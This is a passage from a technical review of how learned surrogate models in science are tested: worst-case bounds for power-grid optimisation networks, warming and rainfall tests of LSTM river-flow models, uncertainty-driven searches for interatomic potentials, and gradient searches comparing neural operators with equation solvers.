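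Line overloads are harder to correct than generator settings because an operator can hold a generator within its limits but can't directly set the flow on a line. For the voltage networks, bound training removed verified line overloads on the 57-bus grid and cut them at least sevenfold on the others. The power networks have no such guarantee, and on the 300-bus test loads the bound-trained network overloaded lines more than the ordinary one (1.77 against 1.20 in the paper's normalised units).

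Bound training had a mixed effect on power balance. The bus-by-bus agreement between the predicted voltages and the requested real power fell from 89.5% to 84.9% on the 793-bus grid but rose slightly on the 300-bus grid. The verified figures don't include the power-balance mismatch, the only one of these quantities that a law of physics governs.

Verification tools have improved since then, at least for narrower questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 98.6% of the problems on AC power flow networks, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The benchmark's designers had set its difficulty so that a simple gradient search found no counterexamples, so these six show that such a search can miss violations. But each problem covers only small changes around a single known load,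 a far smaller region than the full range of loads.

### Narrowing the load range

Both groups recomputed the worst case on narrower ranges without retraining. They raised the lower end and lowered the upper end by equal amounts, up to 20 percentage points, where only a single load at 80% of the maximum remained. The worst case can't increase as the range narrows, because no new loads are added, so the important result is how fast it falls.

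In the two-bus grid, the worst overload shrinks in proportion to the range of demands. With both demands between 70% and 90%, the range is half as wide and the worst overload is 2 MW instead of 4. The worst-case figures for the real networks fell much more sharply. Venzke and colleagues found that for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids, narrowing the range to between 68% and 92%, or 60% of its original width, cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. They suggest training a network on a wider range than the one where it will be used.

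That advice is hard to follow at the upper end of the load range. The same researchers avoided loads above 100% because the optimal power flow problem then often has no solution, which leaves nothing to train on. Restricting the network to loads up to 92% instead would exclude peak demand, when the grid has the least room for error.

In the AC study, narrowing the load range removed nearly all of the power networks' violations, leaving at most 5% of any original figure. The voltage networks kept large bounds even on tiny ranges. One can compute the violation at a single load by running the network, so a large bound on a tiny range mostly reflects the looseness of the method. One cause is that the first version of the paper encloses each product of voltage and current between flat surfaces. When two factors both equal 1, for example, the surfaces limit their product to between 0 and 2 if each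 factor can range from 0 to 2, and to between 0.99 and 1.01 if each can range from 0.9 to 1.1. Narrowing the load range therefore reduces both the real violation and the overestimate, and the published curves don't show how much of the drop comes from each.

### Whether every load can vary independently

These studies let each load vary independently between 60% and 100%. Real loads tend to rise and fall together because they depend on the same weather, working hours and television schedules. *Learning-based AC-OPF Solvers on Realistic Network and Realistic Loads* (2022) criticises earlier work for assuming independent loads, and Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, warn that varying each bus separately may lose realistic patterns across space and time. Giraud and colleagues trained their neural networks on loads with a correlation of 0.75, but verified them over the full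 range with each load varying independently. The training data therefore contained few examples of the lopsided load combinations that the verification covered.

When each load can vary independently within its own range, a proof that no combination of loads causes an overload also covers every realistic combination in those ranges. If the solver finds an overload, the loads that cause it still need to be checked for realism, because the solver may have paired full demand in one street with minimum demand in the next.

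*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more plausible envelope, in which all loads scale by a shared factor between 80% and 120% and each load can vary by a further 5% either way. *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025) generates training loads similarly, taking the shared factor from recorded demand and adding local noise. In the two-bus grid, demands that stay within 5 percentage points of a shared level can overload the line by at most 1 MW. Venzke and colleagues could have tied the loads together without changing their method, which accepts any linear limits on the loads. Running both envelopes would show how much of the 998 MW on the 118-bus grid depends on loads moving in opposite directions.

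An envelope that ties the loads together too closely, such as one fitted to ordinary days, would exclude some foreseeable conditions. A large factory can shut down in seconds, and clouds can cut rooftop solar output in one town while the next stays sunny. One compromise is to let groups of loads vary separately, as in one of the three sampling schemes in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (2023).

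The 60% to 100% range is also too narrow in some respects, since demand on a mild night can fall below 60% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues also assume a fixed set of lines, but operators take lines out for repair and storms knock out others. When a line is out, power flows through the grid differently, and a certificate for the intact grid no longer applies.

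## River flow: testing how models respond to warming and rain

A power grid follows equations that engineers can write down, so a tester can calculate the flow on every line. This isn't possible for a river basin, because rain passes through snow, plants, soil and rock that no one has mapped in detail. Hydrologists often know only the direction in which a river should respond to a change in the weather, and in some cases they disagree even about that.

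A rainfall-runoff model predicts the flow at a basin's outlet from the weather over the basin. Hydrologists traditionally use conceptual models, which treat the basin as a few connected stores of water, such as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. They adjust the rates at which the stores fill and drain until the model matches the basin's flow record. The learned alternative is usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the weather day by day and keeps an internal memory, so that January's snow can affect the flow predicted for May. Developers train one LSTM on hundreds of basins at once and give it fixed attributes of each basin, such as its elevation and soil type.

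The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average)².

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. LSTMs usually score higher than conceptual models, though *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches deep learning on three continents.

### Why past flow can't settle the question

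A high score is weak evidence that a model sends water to the right places. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water scored 0.97, and the one that sent 15% of its water to a hidden sink scored 0.93.

The problem gets worse when someone uses the model to predict flow in a warmer climate. Suppose a basin receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. If warming raises evaporation by 5%, the river loses 30 mm, or 7.5% of its flow. If it raises evaporation by 12%, the river loses 18%. Water managers would plan differently for these two futures, but no one has flow measurements from either.

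Past warm spells are a poor substitute, because warm weather also tends to be sunny, and sunshine evaporates water too. A model that uses temperature to account for the effect of sunshine can fit the record very well, and its error appears only when temperature rises without an increase in sunshine.

### Ten percent more rain, one degree more warmth

Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, compared an LSTM with two conceptual models, HBV and GR4neige. They trained the LSTM on 671 US basins together and fitted the conceptual models to each basin separately. They then made one change at a time to the recorded precipitation P and temperature T, and computed the change in predicted flow Q:

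- ΔQ_P = Q(1.1 P, T) − Q(P, T), for 10% more precipitation;
- ΔQ_T = Q(P, T + 1 °C) − Q(P, T), for one degree of warming.

More precipitation should raise the flow. Warming should lower it in basins without snow, because more water evaporates. In snowy basins, warming raises the flow early in the season, because more precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier, and lowers it later, when the snow has run out. Reichert and colleagues therefore sorted the basins by elevation and chose four low, four intermediate and four very high ones.

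| Basins | Change | Expected flow | Conceptual models | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, warm | More precipitation | Higher | As expected | As expected, similar size |
| Low, warm | Warmer | Lower, mostly in summer | As expected | Often higher, especially in floods |
| Very high, cold | More precipitation | Higher | As expected | As expected, but smaller and smoother |
| Very high, cold | Warmer | Higher, then lower | As expected | As expected, but smaller and smoother |

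The intermediate basins showed a mixture of the two patterns, which made them harder to judge.

Even the simple expectation that more rain raises river flow has exceptions. Flood waves travel faster in deeper water, so extra rain can make a flood peak arrive earlier and leave the river slightly lower just afterwards than it would otherwise have been. A test requiring that more rain never lower the flow on any day would reject a correct model. Reichert and colleagues allowed for these brief reversals and judged the overall pattern.

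In the high basins, all three models passed because their responses went in the right direction, but the LSTM's responses were considerably smaller than the others', and the test can't determine which size is right. The results from the twelve basins also can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because the sample included only basins where every model scored above 0.8 during calibration.

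### A response that changed sign with the training data

The LSTM's prediction that low basins would produce more flow when warmer could have been right. It had data from hundreds of climates, so it might have captured effects of warming on vegetation that the experts and their conceptual models left out. Reichert and colleagues retrained it to investigate.

Removing basin attributes that could stand in for temperature or rain didn't solve the problem, but removing high basins from the training data did. Versions of the LSTM were trained on 515, 361 and 211 of the lower basins, with five random starting points each. The version with 211 basins, all with an average elevation below 300 m, mostly predicted less flow under warming, as the experts expected. The original LSTM and the version with 515 basins mostly predicted more. All the versions fitted the flow records very well.

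This is stronger evidence than the failed test, because it doesn't depend on the experts. Two versions of the network predict opposite responses in the same basin, so at least one is wrong. A likely explanation is that warm weather raises flow in snowy basins, and the network applied this pattern to basins without snow. The study did not test that explanation directly.

### Four degrees of warming and two estimates of evaporation

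Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, found a way to test the size of a model's response without knowing the correct value. The test uses potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount of water that would evaporate from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited. The Hamon formula calculates PET from temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also accounts for energy from sunlight. The two give similar values in the present climate. After 4 °C of warming with unchanged sunlight, the Hamon value is about 16% higher on average. Earlier research indicates that temperature-based formulas like Hamon exaggerate the effect of warming.

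A sound model should therefore predict a smaller loss of river flow with the Priestley–Taylor values than with the Hamon values, even though the warming is the same. Wi and Steinschneider trained each model once with each formula, using 141 basins around the Great Lakes. The three conceptual models passed this test, with median predicted losses of 17% to 25% with Hamon and 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted a loss of about 20% with Priestley–Taylor, about the same as with Hamon, so its predictions evidently depended on temperature and very little on PET.

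An LSTM trained on more data, from 531 basins across the United States, still predicted a loss of about 25%. To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US basins with almost equal rainfall. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow and 20% more PET, but it also got 9% more sunlight. The same warming without the extra sunlight would raise PET by only about 11.5%. The LSTM had apparently treated the whole difference between warm and cool basins as an effect of temperature.

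### Conserving water and capping evaporation

Enforcing conservation of mass didn't solve the problem. The mass-conserving LSTM that Wi and Steinschneider tested still responded to warming in nearly the same way with both PET formulas. This network tracks every millimetre of precipitation through its internal stores, and water that never reaches the river goes into a "trash cell", which represents evaporation and other losses. The network can't create water, but there is no limit on how much it can discard.

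They then added a limit on the losses:

predicted flow = water released to the river + max(0, water in the trash cell − PET).

If the network discards 5 mm on a day when PET is 3 mm, the extra 2 mm goes back to the river. Under this cap, the network lost much less flow with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon, and its losses were close to those of the conceptual models. On basins and years outside the training data, its median NSE was 0.66, only slightly below the ordinary LSTM's 0.68. Conceptual models using settings from a nearby basin reached at most 0.50.

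The cap worked because it addressed the specific error, a missing link between PET and water loss. It assumes that all lost water evaporates, which is reasonable for the Great Lakes basins but wrong where farms divert water or where it drains underground.

The result also depends on whether the test updates each basin's fixed attributes, which include its average temperature and PET. The main test left these unchanged, which makes the input inconsistent. When Wi and Steinschneider updated them, all three Great Lakes networks, including the capped one, predicted more flow at 15% to 40% of the basins. The network trained across the United States was stable under the same change, probably because its training data included much warmer basins.

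### When the measurements break the water balance

A tester can check conservation of water in a real basin only against measured rain and flow, and rain measurements contain large errors. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that LSTMs might outperform conceptual models because a model that doesn't have to conserve water can learn to correct a biased rain record.

In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with two US weather datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose precipitation totals differ, so at least one must be wrong. They trained an ordinary LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on each dataset, and fitted a conceptual model, SAC-SMA, for comparison.

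| Model | Must conserve water | Median NSE, Daymet | Median NSE, NLDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAC-SMA | Yes | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Enforcing conservation did very little harm to prediction scores in Frame and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that it generally harms prediction. On a related measure of fit, the ordinary LSTM was better than the mass-conserving one in 323 of 531 basins with Daymet data, but in only 249 with NLDAS data. Conservation explains almost none of the gap between the LSTM and SAC-SMA, as they also point out.

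The trash cell probably explains why the constraint did so little damage. Suppose the rain record for the invented basin shows 1,100 mm when only 1,000 mm fell. A mass-conserving network can discard 700 mm instead of 600 and still predict the correct flow of 400 mm. But if evaporation is capped at a PET of 650 mm, at least 450 mm must go to the river, which is 12.5% too much. The cap, which corrected the response to warming, can therefore make a model more vulnerable to biased rain data. This didn't happen around the Great Lakes, where the capped network had the smallest error in total flow on test basins. Rain records that are too low cause a different problem, because no mass-conserving network can release more water than it receives.

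So an imbalance between recorded rain and predicted flow doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the model may be compensating for a faulty gauge or for groundwater from the next valley. Both conceptual models in the study by Reichert and colleagues include terms for groundwater exchange with neighbouring basins. Paired tests are less affected by this problem because both runs use the same biased record.

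### Disagreement about the right response

For some quantities, there is no agreed direction of change to test. Wi and Steinschneider also looked at low flows, meaning flows on the 30% of days with the least flow. With 4 °C of warming and Priestley–Taylor PET, two of the conceptual models mostly predicted higher low flows, while the third predicted lower ones. A tester who derived the rule from one of these models would fail at least one of the others.

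Hydrologists also disagree about which type of model to trust. In *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) argue that an LSTM trained across a continent suits climate studies better than traditional models. They base this partly on how flow responds to precipitation and on simulations for analogue catchments. However, comparing places can mislead if the warmer place is also sunnier, as in the US basin pairs.

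Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on data from 1960–1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. The LSTM was the most accurate, but it overestimated the decline in average flow, predicting 8.5% to 12.6% when the observed decline was 4.6% to 9.4%. HBV and a hybrid, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a conceptual model, matched the observed changes well. All of the models lost more accuracy in snowy catchments. The test uses real weather, so its inputs are physically possible, but it covers only the warming so far, and other conditions changed along with temperature.

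*HydroTuring* instead runs models on an invented catchment with generated weather, where the water balance is exact. It checked each of its 37 tests against models known to be correct and models with deliberate faults. A publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM took the 11 tests that need only runoff and failed six. With 3 °C of warming, its runoff fell as it should, but by only 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of evaporative demand, just short of the required 0.10 mm. In a correct simple model, runoff fell by 0.20 mm. This LSTM reacted too weakly to warming, whereas those around the Great Lakes and the Alps reacted too strongly, so no single correction would suit all of them.

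The same LSTM turned only 7% of the water added to extreme storms into runoff, although the soil couldn't have held the rest. Five versions of a mass-conserving network balanced their water almost perfectly, but each failed two to six other tests. An LSTM trained on real rivers may also fail because the invented catchment is unlike any in its training data, and the developers acknowledge they can't always tell this apart from a physical error.

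### What a search would need

None of these studies searches for the worst case. Reichert et al. and Wi and Steinschneider apply fixed changes to recorded weather, and *HydroTuring* draws its weather at random. Tests with random weather can miss serious faults. One of the deliberately faulty models in *HydroTuring* never releases more than 25 mm of runoff a day, yet it passed the extreme-rain test on four of ten weather sequences.

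Some hydrologists now use directed searches. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) compares LSTMs with HBV across 1,347 German catchments. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves each weather input a small step in the direction that increases the model's error. The LSTMs were generally more robust than HBV, and severe failures were rare. *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) applies a similar search, with several steps instead of one, to an LSTM that predicts river water quality.

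Both studies measure loss of fit rather than test a physical rule, so a model that responds too weakly to rain will look robust. The LSTM that turned 7% of extreme rain into runoff might do very well on such a test.

A search for physical violations could start with warm, snow-free basins, where the expected response is clearest. It would measure a violation as the increase in total annual flow when temperature rises and precipitation stays the same. Using the annual total would keep small shifts in flood timing from counting as failures. LSTMs provide the gradients needed for a fast search.

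The operating envelope would be harder to define. The Great Lakes LSTM takes nine weather variables for each of 365 days, or 3,285 numbers. The search could start from recorded years and adjust only a few quantities, such as the warming in each season, while recalculating humidity and PET to match.

Where experts can't agree on a rule, the search could instead look for the weather in which two equally accurate LSTMs differ most in their predictions of the effect of warming. At least one of the models must be wrong there, so hydrologists could concentrate on those conditions.

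## Forces between atoms: limiting the search to likely configurations

Chemists already search for inputs where equally accurate models disagree, as hydrologists could do with their LSTMs. The chemists' surrogate is a learned interatomic potential, which takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and returns the group's energy and the force on each atom. It replaces a quantum calculation, usually density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons are distributed around the nuclei.

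Researchers mainly use these potentials for molecular dynamics, in which a program repeatedly computes the forces and moves every atom a tiny step. Simulating five picoseconds (trillionths of a second) can take 10,000 steps, so running DFT at every step is slow. A surrogate is much faster, but a wrong force can push the atoms into positions unlike any in the training data, where its next prediction may be worse.

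### What physics requires of the forces

The energy must stay the same when someone moves, rotates or mirrors the whole group of atoms, or swaps two atoms of the same element. The forces must rotate with the atoms.

The forces must also conserve energy, so each force has to equal the negative gradient of the potential energy E, F = −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position. Moving the atoms around any closed path then takes no net work, and an isolated molecule keeps the same total energy.

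Many potentials meet this second requirement by design, because they predict only the energy and obtain the forces by differentiating it. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) used such networks in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*. They therefore searched for a different failure, configurations where the surrogate is likely to disagree with DFT.

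### Probability times disagreement

Limits set by hand don't suit molecules. Even in ammonia, which has only four atoms, moving each one at random soon crushes or breaks a bond. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues instead favor configurations with low energy. They train several networks on the same problem, a group known as an ensemble, and maximise

p(x) σ²(x), where p(x) = exp(−E(x)/kT) / Q.

Here x is a configuration, E(x) is the average energy that the networks predict for it, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The exponential is the Boltzmann factor, which gives the relative probability of a state at temperature T. It falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the energy rises by kT. Q is the sum of the same factor over the training data. Because Q is the same for every configuration, it doesn't affect which one the search selects.

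The variance σ² measures how much the networks' predicted forces differ. For each force component, the program adds up the squared differences from the average prediction and divides by the number of networks minus one. It then averages the results over all components. If five networks predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for one component, that component's variance is 0.5. If they predict 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, it is 22.5.

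An invented example shows the effect of temperature. Energies are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), variances are in arbitrary units, and the scores omit Q.

| Configuration | Predicted energy | Variance | Score at kT = 5 | Score at kT = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly stretched | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| B, strongly bent | 20 | 10 | 0.18 | 3.68 |

A scores higher at the lower temperature because B is too improbable for its larger variance to compensate. The two scores are equal at kT = 7.8, and B scores higher at the higher temperature.

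This makes the Boltzmann factor a soft operating envelope. It rules out no configuration, but an improbable one needs a large variance to be selected. The tester chooses how soft the envelope is by setting T, which need not be the temperature of the simulations. For ammonia, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set kT to 20 kcal/mol, equivalent to about 10,000 K, so that the temperature would not limit the search. Their hottest simulations ran at 1,000 K, where kT is about 2 kcal/mol. A configuration at 40 kcal/mol has a Boltzmann factor of 0.14 in the search but about two billionths at 1,000 K, so the search could select configurations that the simulations would almost never reach.

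### From 78 ammonia geometries to stable simulations

The search starts from a known configuration, shifts the atoms slightly at random, and then follows the gradient to increase the score. The researchers run DFT on the result, add the correct energy and forces to the training data, and retrain all the networks. Each repetition produces a new generation of the surrogate. Unlike the Bombardier engineers, the researchers can get a correct label for any altered input by running one quantum calculation.

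They first tried the method on an artificial energy surface with two valleys, giving the networks data from only one. Over more than 100 repetitions, random sampling collected more data than the search but ended with a median error two to three times higher.

For ammonia, five networks started with 78 training geometries, and each round of the search added 30. The test was the molecule's inversion, in which the nitrogen atom passes through the plane of the three hydrogens. The initial networks underestimated the energy barrier by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol, although nobody had added the path over the barrier to the training data.

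None of the first generation's molecular dynamics runs were stable, because atoms always collided or flew apart. In the third generation, after 60 added calculations, 83% of runs were stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly distorted geometries. The methods section lists only 30 random geometries at the distortion size used in the main comparison, so the random baseline may have had half as much new data, which could exaggerate the search's advantage.

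Alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two bonds that rotate easily, was harder. The researchers started with 10,000 snapshots and labelled all the data with a conventional force field, a set of simple formulas, instead of DFT. Moving atoms individually didn't make the simulations more robust, even after the training set had grown by about 20%. Searching over the two rotation angles, with 50 new configurations per round, did make them more robust, so the choice of search variables evidently mattered more than the amount of data.

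Two years later, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) repeated the ammonia test in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, using a newer network design and four measures of uncertainty. With the same 78 geometries, 50% of their ensemble's runs were already stable before any search. Adding 40 geometries raised the share of stable runs by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points for three of the measures and by 52 for the fourth. In silica glass, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer after one round of searching but got worse after the next, even though the error on test data kept falling.

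### When the surrogate sets its own limits

The probability in the score depends on the energy predicted by the surrogate, which is the model under test. Suppose configuration C has two atoms almost on top of each other and a true energy of 200 kcal/mol, but the networks predict −10 on average, with a variance of 10. Its score is 16.5 at kT = 20, well above B's 3.68. With the true energy, the score would be 0.0005. Lowering the temperature to kT = 5 raises C's score to 74, even though a lower temperature should make the envelope stricter.

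Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues encountered this problem in a one-dimensional test. They report in their supporting information that the score can grow towards infinity where the predicted energy turns negative far from the data. They limited the number of steps to keep the search from going too far, so the step limit was also part of the envelope.

A configuration with a falsely low predicted energy is still worth finding, because simulations that use the surrogate will tend to move toward it. Tan and colleagues suggest such false minima as a possible cause of their early unstable runs. The surrogate's probabilities describe which configurations its simulations will visit, and these may differ from the ones real atoms visit. A tester can check whether a configuration belongs in the operating envelope by recomputing its Boltzmann factor with the true energy, which DFT has already supplied.

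Recomputing can't detect the opposite error, in which the surrogate assigns a falsely high energy to a configuration that real molecules often adopt. The search will avoid that configuration, so nobody will run DFT on it.

### Disagreement is not error

The search also maximises disagreement between networks, which is only a stand-in for error. If the true force in the earlier example were 20, the five predictions between 9 and 11 would all be wrong by about half, yet their variance would be only 0.5. Networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake where that data has gaps. High variance doesn't necessarily mean high error either, as Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues acknowledge. Only the DFT calculation shows whether the search has found a counterexample.

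How well an ensemble's uncertainty tracks its error depends on the system. Tan and colleagues trained on ammonia geometries with energies up to 5 kcal/mol and tested on energies up to 100 kcal/mol. The ensemble's variance rose steadily with its error, as the search requires. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result for carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 models, and computed the energies of crystals such as diamond and graphite and the frequencies at which their atoms vibrate. Outside the range of the training data, the uncertainty often levelled off or even fell as the errors grew. A search for high uncertainty would miss those errors. Larger ensembles are unlikely to solve the problem, since these already had 100 models, compared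 with five for ammonia.

Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, use uncertainty to steer a simulation instead. They replace the predicted energy E with

E − τu,

where u is the uncertainty and τ sets the strength of the bias. Atoms move towards low energy, so they now also drift towards uncertain configurations. The 2021 search does something similar, because maximising p(x) σ²(x) is the same as minimising E − kT ln σ². The difference is that the search climbs to a nearby peak, while a simulation keeps moving and can cross from one stable shape of the molecule to another.

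The table shows the results for alanine dipeptide, again with labels from a conventional force field. Coverage measures how much of the range of the two rotation angles the simulations explored, up to a maximum of 1.

| Simulation | Coverage | Energy error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 K | 0.58 | 30.29 |
| Biased, 300 K | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary, 1,200 K | 0.97 | 1.47 |

The bias cut the error by a factor of 15 at 300 K, but heating the molecule reduced it slightly more. Biasing is more useful for materials that would fall apart at high temperatures, or when nobody knows which temperature to use. Zaverkin and colleagues did not run the 2021 search for comparison, so their results don't show which method finds failures with fewer quantum calculations.

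They also found that uncalibrated uncertainties often underestimate the true error, so simulations can reach unphysical configurations. They therefore multiply every uncertainty by a constant, chosen so that the true error exceeds the scaled uncertainty in at most, say, 5% of cases. Like the correction for braking distance, this is reliable only for conditions similar to the calibration data, and both methods deliberately search outside those conditions.

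### Testing energy conservation directly

Some newer potentials predict forces directly instead of differentiating an energy. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) estimates that differentiation takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction. But a direct design does not guarantee that the forces conserve energy, which testers can check without running DFT.

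Suppose the force on an atom at horizontal position x points upward with strength F = cx. If the atom moves around a square with sides of length 1, going up at x = 1 and down at x = 0, the force does work c on the way up and none on the other three sides, so every lap creates energy c from nothing. The fault can also be detected at a single point. If a force conserves energy, moving the atom right must change the upward force at the same rate as moving it up changes the rightward force. Here the first rate is c and the second is zero.

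Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure the inequality over all pairs of coordinates as

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where J is the table of responses and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. λ is zero for forces that conserve energy. On a few configurations of liquid water it was 0.004 for a direct-force network trained on water and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose potential.

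These small values had large effects. Simulations that should have kept the total energy constant heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond with the water network, and ten times as fast with ORB. A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold a set temperature, can hide the problem. With one type of thermostat, the average temperature in the ORB simulation was only 1 degree too high, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Bigi and colleagues avoid this by correcting direct forces with differentiated ones every eighth step, which takes only about 20% longer than using direct forces alone.

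A model that computes forces by differentiating an energy can still fail to conserve energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) compared versions of one model in 100-picosecond simulations of seven molecules. One version with differentiated forces failed the energy conservation test when its list of neighbouring atoms changed abruptly, but passed after the researchers made those changes smooth.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) describes the broadest recent test, which put 64 published potentials through 14 checks of symmetry, energy conservation and other properties that hold for any material. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, although the reported errors on held-out data were small for all the models. A simple textbook formula that obeys the rules exactly scored 0.99, which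 indicates how much numerical error alone lowers the score. The effect of the design shows in two versions of ORB that share most of their network: on one conservation check, the version with direct forces scored 0.21 and the one with differentiated forces scored 0.82. Rounding may explain some of the latter's shortfall from a perfect score, because ORB computes with fewer digits than some of the other models.

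Hänseroth and Dreßler also retrained one potential in three ways on 572 DFT calculations for molybdenum disulfide and then simulated a sulfur crystal at 300 K.

| Retraining method | Force error (eV/Å) | Overall score | Sulfur simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free to change | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| Original weights frozen, small additions trained | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
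| Trained on old and new data together | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

A simulation using the model with the lowest force error heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps. The model had passed the symmetry and conservation checks but failed others, including one that tests whether the interaction among three atoms fades as one moves away. A potential can therefore conserve energy perfectly even when its energy surface is badly wrong.

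These scores come from small, fixed test structures, such as clusters of 13 atoms, so despite the title they don't prove that a model will do no worse elsewhere. An adversarial search could look for the configuration with the largest λ, weighted by the Boltzmann factor. It would target a breach of a physical law instead of disagreement between networks. Each step would take little computation, since Hänseroth and Dreßler estimate the asymmetry from random directions, using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of atoms. The surrogate would still supply the energies that define the envelope, so the tester would need DFT to confirm that real atoms could adopt the worst few configurations.

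## Benchmark flow and diffusion equations: comparing the model with a solver at the same input

Unlike DFT, some solvers are fast enough to run at every step of a search. Sun did this in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, so the optimiser searches directly for inputs where the surrogate's output differs from the solver's.

### Three benchmark equations

The tests use three equations that have been standard for neural operators since the Fourier neural operator (FNO) appeared.

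Burgers' equation describes the velocity u of a simplified fluid along a line:

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx,

where the subscripts mean rates of change in time t and position x. The second term lets fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead, which steepens the velocity profile, and the viscosity ν smooths it again. The surrogate receives the velocity at 1,024 points around a loop and predicts the velocity one time unit later.

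Darcy flow describes fluid seeping through porous ground. The input is a map of the ground's permeability, which is either 3 or 12 at each point of an 85 by 85 grid, and the output is the steady pressure. The solver is fast because it doesn't have to step through time.

The Navier–Stokes equations govern ordinary viscous fluids. Sun uses a two-dimensional version that tracks vorticity, the local rate of spin, on a 256 by 256 grid. The surrogate receives ten frames of the flow and predicts the next ten, but the comparison uses only the last predicted frame. The search changes the first input frame, and the solver computes the other nine from it.

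Sun caps the size of the change to the input, because the inputs are random fields that don't describe any particular machine and so have no operating envelope to take limits from. For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, the cap ε applies to the root-sum-square of the change over the grid. With ε = 1 on the Burgers grid, the typical change at a point is about 0.03, for inputs that range from 0 to 1. For Darcy flow, the cap is the number of grid points that may switch between the values 3 and 12. Other researchers let only a few inputs change, as in tests of a nuclear heat exchanger model.

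### Three references for the same prediction

Let F be the surrogate, G the solver, x the original input and δ the change. A search can maximise any of three distances:

- ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the change in the surrogate's own output;
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, the distance from the solver's old answer;
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, the distance from the solver's answer at the changed input.

A one-variable example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the correct output is x², the original input is 3, and the tester allows any input from 2 to 4. One surrogate returns x². Another returns 9 for every input. A third returns x² for inputs above 3 and 9 for inputs below 3.

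| Surrogate | Largest change in own output | Largest distance from old answer | Largest distance from new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Always 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Exact above 3 only | 7, at input 4 | 7, at input 4 | 5, at input 2 |

With a tolerance of 1, the perfect surrogate fails the first two tests and the useless one passes them. The third surrogate fails all three tests. However, the first two searches end at an input of 4, where its prediction is exactly right, and miss the real fault at 2.

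Earlier researchers used the first two distances because someone attacking a forecasting model usually cannot compute what would have happened under slightly different conditions. The recorded outcome is then the only reference available. This limitation does not apply when a solver can compute the outcome under the changed conditions.

### Following the gradient

Sun uses projected gradient ascent, the standard white-box search:

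1. Start from a small or zero change δ.
2. Run the surrogate and the solver at x + δ and compute the distance between their outputs.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance.
4. Add a step in that direction to δ.
5. If δ now exceeds the cap ε, shrink it back to size ε. Return to step 2.

The shrinking in step 5 is the projection. Most of the searches run for 50 or 100 rounds. For Darcy flow, the program uses the gradient to estimate how much switching each point would increase the distance, then switches the points with the largest estimated increases.

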